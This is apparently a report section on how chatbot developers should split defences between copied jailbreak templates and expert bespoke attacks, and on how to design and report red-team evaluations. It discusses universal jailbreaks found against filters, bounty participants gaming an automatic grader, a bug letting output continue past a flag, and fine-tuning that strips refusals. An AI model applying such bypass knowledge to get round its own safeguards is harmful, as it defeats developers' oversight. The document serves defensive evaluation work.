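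Now suppose that 90% of attackers only ever use templates and 10% best-respond. The team still shouldn't go below 0.5, because everyone would then use templates. From 0.5 upwards, the expected harm per attacker is

$$0.9\times0.8(1-x)+0.1\times0.8x=0.72-0.64x$$

The harm keeps falling until *x* = 1, where it is 0.08 because template users always fail and best responders succeed 80% of the time. The even split still gives 0.40, five times as much. By choosing *x* = 1, the team gives up the minimax guarantee, and the harm would be 0.80 if every attacker were a best responder.

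The same reasoning works for any share *s* of best responders. Moving a little effort towards templates reduces the harm from template users at a rate of 0.8(1 − *s*) and increases the harm from best responders at a rate of 0.8*s*. The reduction is larger when *s* is below one half. The team should therefore put all its effort into templates if best responders are a minority and split it evenly if they are a majority.

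### When experts do more harm

A best responder may also want something more dangerous than a template user does. If each of their successes does *H* times the harm, the increase becomes 0.8*sH*. The two rates are equal when 1 − *s* = *sH*, so the switch comes at

$$s=\frac{1}{1+H}$$

| Harm per best responder's success (*H*) | Share of best responders at which the even split becomes better |
|---|---|
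| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

With 10% best responders, the even split is better when *H* exceeds 9. A developer worried about biological weapons could easily believe that one expert's success is more than nine times as bad as one hobbyist's. For swearing or rude jokes, there is little reason to think experts do more harm than anyone else.

When *H* is large, it is also more harmful to overlook best responders than to prepare for them unnecessarily. Suppose *H* = 100. If there are no best responders, a team that splits its effort evenly suffers 0.40 units of avoidable harm per attacker. If 5% of attackers are best responders and the team has put all its effort into templates, the harm is 4.0 units instead of 2.4, a difference of 1.6. A cautious team can therefore justify preparing for best responders without good evidence that they exist.

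Nobody can measure *H* precisely, and raising it from 10 to 1,000 lowers the threshold from 9% to 0.1%. For the most dangerous subjects, a better estimate of how much harm a successful attack would do may therefore matter more than better data on how people search.

A developer can divide its effort between common and expert attacks differently for each subject. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who put effort into each victim reach far fewer people than mass attackers do. To make up for this, they need a few victims to be worth far more than the rest, and they need to be able to tell which ones. If skilled jailbreakers are similar, they will concentrate on the few subjects where a forbidden answer is worth many hours of work. The developer could spend most of its effort against expert attacks on those subjects and rely on blocking jailbreak templates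 elsewhere.

### Diminishing returns

In the example, the best split jumps from one half to everything as soon as best responders become a minority. The jump comes from the straight lines, which make the last hour of work as useful as the first. Usually the first hours fix the easiest problems. Suppose instead that templates succeed with probability 0.8e⁻⁴ˣ and bespoke attacks with probability 0.8e⁻⁴⁽¹⁻ˣ⁾. With 10% best responders and *H* = 1, the results are:

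| Effort on templates | Expected harm | Harm if everyone best-responds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 77% (the best split) | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.09 | 0.80 |

Ignoring bespoke attacks is now only slightly better than splitting effort evenly, and an allocation between the two is better than either. The even split still wastes effort, but it now causes less than twice the harm of the best split instead of five times as much.

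Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, studied a similar choice for a government dividing $675 million between 47 US urban areas. Each extra dollar spent on a city reduces the chance of a successful attack by less than the one before. A strategic terrorist sees the allocation and attacks wherever the expected loss is highest. A non-strategic one ignores it and, in one version, attacks New York or Chicago with equal probability. The expected property losses per attack in that version, in millions of dollars, were:

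| Government's plan | Non-strategic attacker | Strategic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a strategic attacker and defend six cities | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Assume a non-strategic attacker and defend only New York and Chicago | 7.5 | 57.0 |

The 57.0 is the loss from an attack on San Francisco, which the second plan leaves undefended. If a share *s* of attackers is strategic, the second plan loses 7.5(1 − *s*) + 57*s* on average, which reaches 20.9 when *s* is about 27%. Planning for a strategic attacker is therefore better unless at least 73% of attackers are non-strategic. This was the lowest threshold in the study's main cases. The threshold stayed above 58% when Shan and Zhuang varied the budget, though they acknowledge that it can fall below half in extreme cases.

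They conclude that assuming a strategic attacker is the safer default, and their numbers strongly support this when half of attackers are strategic. In that case, a defender who assumes a strategic attacker would lose 20.9, and the best possible compromise would lose only slightly less, 20.5. But if only 10% of attackers were strategic, the same defender would still lose 20.9, compared with 12.5 under the other plan. Based on jailbreaking records, the share of strategic attackers appears closer to 10% than to 50%, at least among hobbyists.

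The cities example also favors worst-case planning, because its non-strategic attackers choose valuable cities that a strategic plan protects anyway. Defending against bespoke jailbreaks may do less to stop template attacks. Newer models don't always include both strategic and non-strategic attackers. In *Analytical Stackelberg Resource Allocation in Sequential Attacker–Defender Games*, Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025) derive formulas for dividing protection between assets, but their attacker always responds optimally to the defense.

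### Layers that stop both kinds of attack

The worked example treats the two defences as alternatives, although a jailbreak often has to get past the model's refusal training, a filter on the request and another on the answer. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models layered defences against large numbers of AI-driven cyberattacks. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* attacks gets past them all is

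$$1-(1-p^n)^N$$

With ten layers that each fail 43% of the time, a defender can face about five attacks before the risk of a breach reaches 0.1%. With 20 such layers, the defender can face about 21,000 attacks before reaching the same risk. Adding a layer that works against both templates and bespoke attacks could therefore help more than dividing effort better between them.

The formula assumes that the layers fail independently, but safeguards on language models may not. A disguise that makes a request look harmless to the model could also work on a filter, especially if the filter is a similar model. The formula also assumes that attacks are independent of one another, but jailbreakers learn from their failures.

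Lohn therefore also considers attackers who learn. Once they have beaten a layer, they can beat it every time, so getting through all of them takes an average of *n*(1 − *p*)/*p* attempts. For 15 layers with *p* = 5%, the average is only 285 attempts, and it now grows linearly with the number of layers rather than exponentially. The defence then depends on detection. If each attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker, the chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through unnoticed is just under 5%. Doubling the detection rate to 10% reduces that chance to about one in 100 million.

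These figures are based on Lohn's assumption that attackers won't share what they learn, in case defenders are listening. But many jailbreakers post what works, and anyone who reads their posts already knows how to beat some of the layers. Lohn also leaves out that repairing a weakness after catching one attacker can stop others who rely on it, which helps the developer.

### When an attacker's mistake is expensive

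In the worked example with *H* = 1, an attacker's bad choices always help the developer. They may not help when attackers and developers value outcomes differently, and worst-case planning can then fail in another way.

Suppose someone wants attention online. Getting a chatbot to insult its maker would attract the most, and it would cost the developer 1 unit. Getting it to reveal a stranger's home address would attract less attention but cost 10. A rational attacker goes for the insult, so a developer who assumes rationality expects to lose 1. If the attacker misjudges the audience one time in five, the expected loss is

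$$0.8\times1+0.2\times10=2.8$$

Another defence might limit the loss to 2 whichever the attacker chooses. It loses more when the attacker makes no mistake, 2 instead of 1, but it does better on average if attackers make this mistake more than one time in nine. The airport-security defence that Pita and colleagues tested on students failed in a similar way, because it relied on people choosing the door that suited the defender.

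Modelling attackers' mistakes matters more when a likely mistake would do great harm. Żychowski and Mańdziuk simulated 90 network-security games in which they drew each side's payoffs independently, with no loss greater than 1. In the smallest games, against attackers who misperceive probabilities, the plan for a rational attacker scored −0.470 on average, and one that took the misperception into account scored −0.468. A developer gains little from modelling such mistakes if the outcomes are all about equally bad. It should first look for outcomes that are disastrous for the public but of little interest to a rational attacker, because a developer who models attackers as fully rational will overlook them.

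### Why many possible attacks never happen

Most internet users neglect basic precautions yet come to no harm in a given year, contrary to the worst-case view that attackers will find and use any weakness. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) attributes this to the economics of attacking many people at once. A mass attack has to be profitable on average, counting the attempts that fail. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

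Herley argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that most internet users could never have faced a determined attacker of their own. The internet had about two billion users at the time, so even two million attackers would have been outnumbered a thousand to one. An attack makes financial sense only if its average gain exceeds its average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning stolen access into money, both of which can be hard. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the criminal needs one success in 20 attempts, the criminal must find a visible trait about 500 times as common among the good targets as among everyone else. Even a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

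Some attacks, such as mass phishing emails, cost little more to send to a million people than to a thousand. Herley thinks everyone has to defend against these. A defender can neglect attacks that need separate work for each victim, particularly if good victims are rare, hard to recognise or hard to profit from.

Reusing a jailbreak template takes little time, while developing a bespoke jailbreak can take hours, which is a reason to put more effort into defending against templates. A fraudster who wants a chatbot to save two hours of writing has no reason to spend seven hours getting past its safeguards. Attackers may therefore never try to exploit many of the weaknesses that a red team finds.

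However, while most internet users escape attack because there are too few attackers to target them all, a few popular chatbots face nearly all the jailbreakers. Once somebody posts a bespoke jailbreak, others can also repeat it with little effort. Herley limits the argument to attackers who want money, but many jailbreakers do it for fun and may be attracted by the hours of effort that would put off a fraudster.

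### Attackers who avoid new work

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, tested a related idea on a large set of real attacks. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in software, and a new one is expensive to write but cheap to keep using. In their model, an attacker puts off writing another one as long as

$$\frac{C}{rN}>\frac{\delta}{\lambda+\delta}\,(\theta'-\theta)$$

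Here *C* is the cost of the new exploit, *r* the revenue from each compromised computer and *N* the number of potential targets. The attacker's existing exploits work on a share θ of these targets, and the new one would raise that share to θ′. Owners repair their computers at rate λ, and δ measures the attacker's impatience for income.

If the new exploit works only on software that the attacker can already break into, θ′ equals θ and the right-hand side is zero, so any cost is a reason to wait. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will use one exploit for each version of a program and ignore its other flaws. If new exploits cost nothing, attackers no longer have this reason to wait, and they become the all-powerful attackers that worst-case models assume.

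The researchers compiled 2.3 million observations from data collected in July 2013 on more than a million computers running Symantec security software. Each observation paired an attack with a later one on the same kind of system. Attackers were slow to change exploits. About 20% of attack pairs 1,000 days apart used the same exploit, and a new flaw became the more likely target only after roughly 800 days. Repeated attacks on the same flaw were the most common pattern for every type of software, although the predictions about new exploits held less clearly for servers.

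In the main exception, attackers used two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer. This still fits the model, because the code for one exploit was largely a rearrangement of the code for the other, so the second took almost no work to write.

Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that these habits could also arise because only a few people have the skill to write exploits. They think this less likely because many sellers compete in underground markets, but they couldn't settle the question because they couldn't link attacks to individual attackers. Not all criminals have these habits either. People who attack chip-and-PIN bank cards update their small set of methods quickly.

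The finding gives developers a reason to concentrate on the templates people use now, because blocking a popular one could stop many people who won't bother to write another. But rewording a blocked jailbreak, as Shen and colleagues did, usually takes much less work than writing a software exploit, so jailbreaks resemble the Internet Explorer exception more than the general rule. Developers therefore have to block whole families of templates, not just exact copies. An AI agent that rewrites prompts reduces *C* further, so the 2013 data probably overstate how long today's attackers would wait.

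### Where blocked attackers go

In the work-averse model, attackers switch when the old exploit stops paying, so a successful defence can change the attacker mix. Suppose the team in the worked example puts everything into templates, and a share *m* of template users respond by turning to bespoke attacks. With *H* = 1, the expected harm becomes

$$0.8\,(0.1+0.9m)$$

If a fifth of them switch, the harm is 0.22 instead of 0.08. If about 44% switch, it reaches 0.40, the same as under the even split. This assumes that nobody switches under the even split, where templates still work fairly often. Hobbyists used to give up after a few refusals, so a switching rate of 44% was unlikely, but copying and automation make switching easier.

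Attackers can also stop using the chat product. Van hamme points out that some companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples), and that this can remove its refusals more easily than prompting. Blocking templates could therefore move misuse to another of the same company's products. Other attackers may switch to an uncensored model from another source. The developer would then record less misuse while the harm continued elsewhere, so its records can't show how much harm a defence has prevented overall. Moving people to a weaker model may still reduce the harm if it gives them less useful answers.

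### Attacks that the defence prevents

The logs may contain no bespoke attacks because nobody wants to make them, or because the existing defence deters people from trying. Suppose each attempt takes $2 worth of someone's time and a successful answer is worth $50 to them. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 4%, so a defence that cuts it by just two percentage points, from 5% to 3%, deters this attacker completely. If the team then concluded from the empty logs that the defence was unnecessary and dropped it, the attacker would come back.

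The 10% share of best responders in the worked example has the same weakness. If a team measured it while splitting defensive effort evenly, bespoke attacks would have succeeded 40% of the time. Moving all the effort to defending against templates doubles that success rate to 80%, which could make bespoke attacks worthwhile for people who had never tried them. Shan and Zhuang's model leaves out deterrence too.

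Deterrence is a reasonable argument for keeping a defence, but it can be used to justify any defence indefinitely. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) shows that no observation can refute a claim that a precaution is necessary, because the bad outcome may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble, which doesn't prove that the password is secure. Because new attacks can always justify adding precautions but an absence of attacks can't justify removing them, wasteful measures build up, and people have no systematic way to rank them.

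The proof applies only to claims without a time limit, so a developer can avoid the problem by adding one. For example, the developer might predict that relaxing a filter for a random 5% of accounts will increase successful jailbreaks on those accounts by at least a fifth within a month. This test would be reasonable for a filter that blocks rude jokes, but relaxing a filter on biological weapons would be reckless. Even for jokes, a month may be too short for attackers to notice the change, so a null result would be only moderate evidence that the filter deters nobody.

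### What ordinary users lose

Developers have limited working hours, and they can also tolerate blocking only a limited number of harmless requests, which often limits how strict a filter can be. Bespoke attacks are harder to stop without blocking harmless requests because they can look like ordinary messages, while a long template is easy to recognise.

Suppose that one message in 10,000 is a bespoke attack, and that a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Out of a million messages, the filter stops 90 attacks and blocks about 10,000 harmless requests, or about 111 for each attack stopped. This may be acceptable for questions about dangerous viruses, but hardly for all requests to write an email. Tests of filters by Nasr and colleagues show that the losses can be much larger in practice.

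Adding layers increases these losses as well as the protection. If each layer wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others, ten layers block 18% and 20 layers block 33%. Lohn notes that defences can annoy users and slow their work, which limits how many a defender can add. AI might help by checking flagged messages cheaply, so that a strict filter doesn't have to block everything it flags.

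Narrow repairs often disrupt users less than broad ones. Allodi and colleagues suggest that blocking the one exploit in wide use can be better than a full software update, which may fix flaws that nobody attacks and break features that people need. A chatbot developer could similarly block a popular family of jailbreak templates instead of training the model to be more cautious about everything.

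The worked example can include these costs. Suppose that work on bespoke attacks costs ordinary users *k*(1 − *x*) units per attacker, while work on templates costs them nothing. Moving effort towards templates now saves 0.8(1 − *s*) + *k* and still costs 0.8*sH*, so the threshold becomes

$$s=\frac{1+k/0.8}{1+H}$$

With *k* = 0.4, the threshold rises by half, from 50% to 75% when *H* = 1 and from about 1% to 1.5% when *H* = 100. The burden on users can therefore determine the team's choice when experts do no more harm than other attackers. If 10% of attackers are best responders and *H* = 100, that burden would have to be about 18 times higher before the team should stop defending against bespoke attacks.

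## Designing and reporting an evaluation with realistic attackers

To divide its effort sensibly, a developer needs to know how often each kind of attacker would succeed. This takes a separate test for each kind, because people who paste templates and experts with a hundred hours to spare need different instructions, budgets and rewards. The tester names the harm, defines the attackers, recruits or simulates them, measures their success, reports the results for each kind side by side, combines them, and repeats the tests after release.

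### Naming the harm

The tester should first say exactly which harm the evaluation covers, because safeguards that work for one subject may not work for another. Xander Davies, who leads jailbreak research at the UK AI Security Institute, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects on the same model. The developer had invested much more in protecting the biological subjects. If a test mixed both kinds of question, its result would depend mostly on how many of each it contained.

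Safeguards can also cover a subject unevenly. The UK AI Security Institute found that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak, while refusing others in the same category. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty for jailbreaking a set of Anthropic's filters, with ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Four of the submitted jailbreaks got a reasonably detailed answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 got one to the easiest. The researchers recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered.

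The tester should then state how much harm a successful attack would do, which depends partly on who gets the answer. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors" with biological and chemical weapons. A hobbyist who got the same answers might be unable to use them.

### Defining attacker profiles

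An attacker profile is an attacker model for one kind of person or program. Four profiles cover most of the behaviour in the records, though the budgets here are only examples:

| Profile | Knowledge | Access | Budget | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | Published templates | Chat window, one account | 5 attempts | An answer looks usable or the templates seem dead |
| Persistent hobbyist | Published templates, plus whatever the refusals give away | Chat window, one or two accounts | 100 attempts over several evenings | An answer looks usable or it gets tedious |
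| Funded expert | Full description of the safeguards | Direct programming access, many accounts, automated tools | 100 hours | A jailbreak works across the whole subject or the money runs out |
| Automated attacker | Published templates and a score for each reply | Direct programming access, many accounts | 10,000 queries | It reaches its target or the budget runs out |

The tester should base the budgets on data where possible. The median Crucible user made 18 attempts, so a budget of 100 attempts represents an unusually persistent user. The tester should also update the profiles regularly, because a copier who asks an AI agent to write a script becomes an automated attacker.

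Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats a copier as the most likely threat for biological weapons. Anthropic expects making such a weapon to take months and a non-expert to need dozens of answers along the way. This person would therefore want a universal jailbreak that keeps working, and would probably look for one that anybody can find by searching the internet for "jailbreak".

This profile assumes that a short burst of help wouldn't be enough. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a complete plan in a single session, and says it is less confident in its safeguards in that case. A tester who shares this doubt could add a profile for an attacker who needs only one successful session.

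### Recruiting or simulating each attacker

Copiers are the easiest to simulate. The tester collects published templates, inserts the test questions and sends the resulting prompts, starting with the most popular templates because people find those first. The collection should include lightly reworded versions, since anybody can change a few words.

To test against persistent hobbyists, an evaluation needs real people, because the main unknown is when they give up. Public exercises can supply them. In late 2024, NIST ran a pilot called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for it. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, by Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), reports that 457 people enrolled in its red-teaming exercise, which was open to any adult living in the United States. Participants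 tried to make chatbots reveal television spoilers, recommend unsuitable food or invent travel information.

The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, which made it safe to invite the public. But someone who gives up on a plot twist after ten minutes might spend all evening trying to get information they wanted more. The exercise is therefore better evidence of which methods people try than of how long a motivated person would persist.

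The organisers then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise at a security conference. This is an easy way to find skilled people, but the second group's results no longer represent the public. A third exercise, in Singapore, covered nine countries and their languages. An evaluator could use the same approach to check whether a safeguard that works in English also works against hobbyists who write in Thai.

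Evaluators usually have to hire funded experts. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these experts from contractors, crowdworkers and volunteers, who differ in pay, expertise and relationship to the organiser. It also warns that repeated exposure to harmful material can distress testers. This is a good reason to automate repetitive work, although Zhang and colleagues think automation alone would miss risks that depend on local context.

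The tester should run several different automated attack programs, because each can miss weaknesses that another finds. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. At least one program should be new to the defence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which half of the fixed jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data.

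### What testers know, earn and risk

The tester should tell each group about as much as the attackers it represents would know. Copiers and hobbyists get no description of the safeguards, while experts get a full one, following Kerckhoffs's principle. Deciding what feedback to give is harder, because feedback can help people more than a description does.

In the bounty that Sharma and colleagues describe, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 became active. Participants knew the design of the filters. For most of the programme, they could submit a jailbreak, learn which answers had passed, and try again. Nobody got all ten answers with a single jailbreak.

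In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration in which an automatic grader gave participants feedback as they worked. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The questions had changed since the bounty, so the better feedback may not explain the whole difference in results. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have no such grader and would have to test an answer by following its instructions. Testers should give experts a grader if they want to find weaknesses, and withhold it if they want to estimate how often real attackers succeed.

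Prizes should also fit the attacker profile. A large prize suits experts, but it would keep hobbyists working long after they would normally quit, so hobbyists should get a flat fee and be free to leave at any time. The bounty may have paid experts too little. It paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour. Participants also received the money once an answer had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to improve it further. Anthropic later raised the maximum from $15,000 to $35,000 and paid extra for more detailed answers. By February 2026, its standing bounty paid up to $45,000.

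The tester also has to decide whether to ban people who keep triggering the safeguards. Turning off bans and monitoring lets people search freely, so the test finds more weaknesses, but leaving them on comes closer to what attackers face after release. Anthropic left its filters unchanged during the demonstration and didn't investigate suspicious users, as it would have in normal service. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra likewise covered only the model, without the additional filters OpenAI uses in production. It is best to run both versions if the budget allows, and otherwise to say which one produced the results.

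### Grading the answers

A jailbroken model may give an answer that is wrong or too vague to use, so checking only for refusals isn't enough. Sharma and colleagues had unguarded models answer each question and turned the main points of those answers into a checklist. Another model then scored each jailbroken answer against the checklist. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as a typical unguarded one.

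The threshold for passing changed the results. Of 113 submitted jailbreaks, nine passed on more than six of the ten questions, but none passed on more than five when the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives. Many of the best scores also came from exploiting the checklist, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the points. Someone who knows the subject should therefore read the highest-scoring answers.

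One submission did seem to succeed completely, because a software error let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after a filter had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the filter had worked. That is reasonable in a study of filters, but an evaluation of a whole product should count it, since an attacker wouldn't care which part had failed.

Jailbreaks can also make the model less capable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, but 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. A tester can use harmless questions like these to estimate how useful a jailbroken model would be to an attacker.

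Graders can fail too. In the public demonstration, the automatic grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% for one question. Human graders also struggled in the ARIA pilot, where the subjects were much simpler. In 111 of the 964 risk annotations listed in NIST (2025), the grader couldn't tell whether the application had broken its rules.

### Measuring success against budget

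The most useful result is a curve showing the share of attackers who have succeeded after each number of attempts. OpenAI reports the same information from the defender's side for GPT-6 Astra. The attackers in its evaluation converse with the model and adjust to its answers. The model passes at *n* attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so a model that rarely fails on a single attempt can still do badly when attackers get many.

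The time to the first break shows how much work it takes to get past a defence. Davies's team measures this time for universal jailbreaks, and needed between about 30 minutes and about five hours to find one for recent models from different companies. He calls time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on the testers as well as the model, and his team has spent two years developing better attacks, so a model that takes them five hours now may be considerably stronger than one that took five hours in 2024. Testers can partly correct for this by attacking an older model again with their current methods.

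Attempts and hours can also give different impressions of the same test. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that people spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's newest filters and made about 198,000 attempts. That is about one attempt every 32 seconds, so some participants were probably running programs or resending the same text. A tester should record the hours, the attempts, and how many of the attempts were distinct.

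The third result to report is how attempts and successes were spread across participants. A few people made most of the attempts in the injection contests, so a report should give the number of people who succeeded and the share of attempts made by the most active participants.

The tester should also say whether results are individual or pooled, and ideally report both. In Sharma and colleagues' bounty, no single submission succeeded on all ten questions, but each question had at least four passing submissions, so the participants together had answered all ten. The individual result better indicates what a lone attacker could do, while the pooled result is more relevant if attackers share what they find.

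### Comparing filters when breaks are rare

Cunningham and colleagues compared four generations of Anthropic's filters. They counted a high-risk break when one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions:

| Filters | Queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One filter that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
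| Cheap filter first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The production version has the lowest rate, but with only one break the estimate is very uncertain. If breaks occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 queries. The previous generation's rate of 0.019 lies well inside it. The interval should be wider, because one person's queries aren't independent. Anthropic also replaced half of the questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems, so some of the differences between systems may come from changes to the test.

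The only break of the production version took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest break of any other version. That is encouraging, but the production version also faced the fewest queries. The quickest break time usually falls as more people try, so a fair comparison would give each version the same amount of testing.

### What zero breaks can establish

Suppose that testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a probability *p* of success, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the data:

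$$p = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1% per attempt. A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

Even with a bound of 1%, an attacker whose success rate equals the bound would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a successful jailbreak.

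The attempts also have to be independent. If 30 people each send one idea ten times, the testers have tried only 30 ideas, and the upper bound on the chance that a new idea works is about 9.5%.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to attackers like those in the sample. If the testers recruited 300 hobbyists, the result gives no bound for experts. Even a random sample can miss the few attackers who could break the defence. If one attacker in 300 could break it, a random sample of 300 has a 37% chance of including none of them.

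Anthropic's two-stage filters, the third system in the table, show how misleading the bound can be. Bounty participants made 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions, so the shortcut would give an upper bound of about one in 190,000 per query. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty result describes only the bounty participants, and the experts' findings should have had a separate line in the results.

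### A sample report

The report should give each profile its own line and connect it to a decision. In this invented example, a developer has tested a chatbot for help with biological weapons, with bans off:

| Profile | Test | Success within budget | First break | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier | 200 published templates | 5% after five random picks, because two templates work | First attempt | Block both templates and reworded versions before release |
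| Persistent hobbyist | 60 people, up to 100 attempts each | None after 20 attempts, 3 people after 100 | 41st attempt | Repeat the test with bans on to see whether they stop these three |
| Funded expert | 4 people, 100 hours each | None after 10 hours, 2 people after 100 | 26 hours | Delay release until the team has repaired both weaknesses |
| Automated attacker | 10 runs of 10,000 queries | None after 1,000 queries, 6 runs after 10,000 | Query 2,300 | Limit queries per customer and flag near-identical prompts |

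Each line also needs a measure of uncertainty. With three successes among 60 hobbyists, the 95% interval for the solve rate is roughly 1% to 14%. With two among four experts, it is 7% to 93%, so the expert test is too small to estimate a rate. It does show that a break is possible and roughly how long one takes, which is enough to justify the delay. The report should also give the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. The filters in Anthropic's first bounty had good results, but they refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, and few people would have wanted to use such a product.

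A single average would hide the most important line, the one for funded experts. Suppose that 90% of attackers are copiers, 9% are hobbyists, 0.9% use automation and 0.1% are funded experts, and that the average success rate is about 5.5%. Blocking the two templates reduces the average to about 1%, but half of the experts would still succeed. A developer who wants one number should weight each success by its harm, as when dividing defensive effort, and still publish the separate lines.

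The ARIA pilot combined its results more cautiously. NIST gave each application three risk scores from 0 to 10, based on tests with a fixed list of prompts, with red-teamers, and with people using it normally. In the three examples that NIST published, each application's overall score equals its highest score. Red-teamers produced the highest score for the travel application, normal users for the television one, and the fixed prompts for the meal planner. These scores measured how valid and reliable the applications were, which is broader than resistance to attack. Still, a tester who had used only red-teamers would have underestimated the risk of the television application and the meal planner.

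### Repeating the tests after release

A test before release can't show how often copiers will later have a working template. Anthropic's *Risk Report* gives an earlier forecast that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak since it introduced its upgraded filters in May 2025. The company pays outside firms to search forums and black markets, but acknowledges that they may not have got into the places where people share such jailbreaks.

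Anthropic also keeps a bounty open all year, with more than 100 active participants a month on average, and normally runs a separate one before any significant change to the filters. The UK AI Security Institute similarly tests OpenAI's biological safeguards on an ongoing basis, rather than once per launch.

Developers should retest new models even if they are more capable. In data from a public contest, the UK AI Security Institute found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. Developers should also retest when the filters change, a new jailbreak template becomes public, or a new tool makes attacks easier to automate.

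Logs from ordinary use could show whether the profiles are still realistic. Anthropic had planned to search past conversations for jailbreaks but gave this less priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on. That may be sensible for catching individual attackers, but it leaves the company with less evidence about who its attackers are, so its profiles depend more on bounties and forums.

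### How these evaluations go wrong

Novices can lower the measured success rate even when the defence hasn't changed. If experts find five breaks in 1,000 attempts, the rate is 0.5%. If novices then add 9,000 failed attempts, it falls to 0.05%. A success rate that falls as more people join, while the number of breaks stays the same, is a sign of this problem. Cunningham and colleagues reduced it by counting only queries from people whom the filters refused more than 5% of the time, which excluded those who had come for the free access.

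Static test sets go out of date. OpenAI built its fixed set for GPT-6 Astra from prompts designed to break earlier GPT models, and it warns that those models score badly for this reason. In a separate announcement, OpenAI said that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI chose those prompts the same way, part of the improvement may come from how it selected them. Near-perfect scores are another sign that a set is out of date, and OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models almost never failed them. The remedy is to keep the old set to check that past weaknesses stay fixed, and to measure current strength with adaptive attackers.

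A language model simulating a hobbyist attacker may write fluent prompts, try a new idea each time and never quit early, whereas real people resend failed text, start with the bare request and leave in the middle of a promising approach. A tester should compare the simulation with human logs on first moves, repetition and the number of attempts before quitting. If the simulated hobbyists almost never repeat themselves, their solve rate probably doesn't apply to real hobbyists.

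The most dangerous mistake is to use a realistic attacker profile as an excuse for ignoring a serious weakness. A developer might know that an expert can get detailed help with a weapon, but release the model anyway because most attackers only copy existing jailbreaks. Signs of this mistake include a serious break reported only in a footnote, or a budget that someone reduced after seeing the results. To prevent it, the developer should set the profiles and the conditions for delaying release before testing begins. The report should list every known serious weakness, including those that fit none of the profiles. If the developer releases the model without repairing a weakness, it should name the person who accepted the risk and set a date for reviewing the decision.
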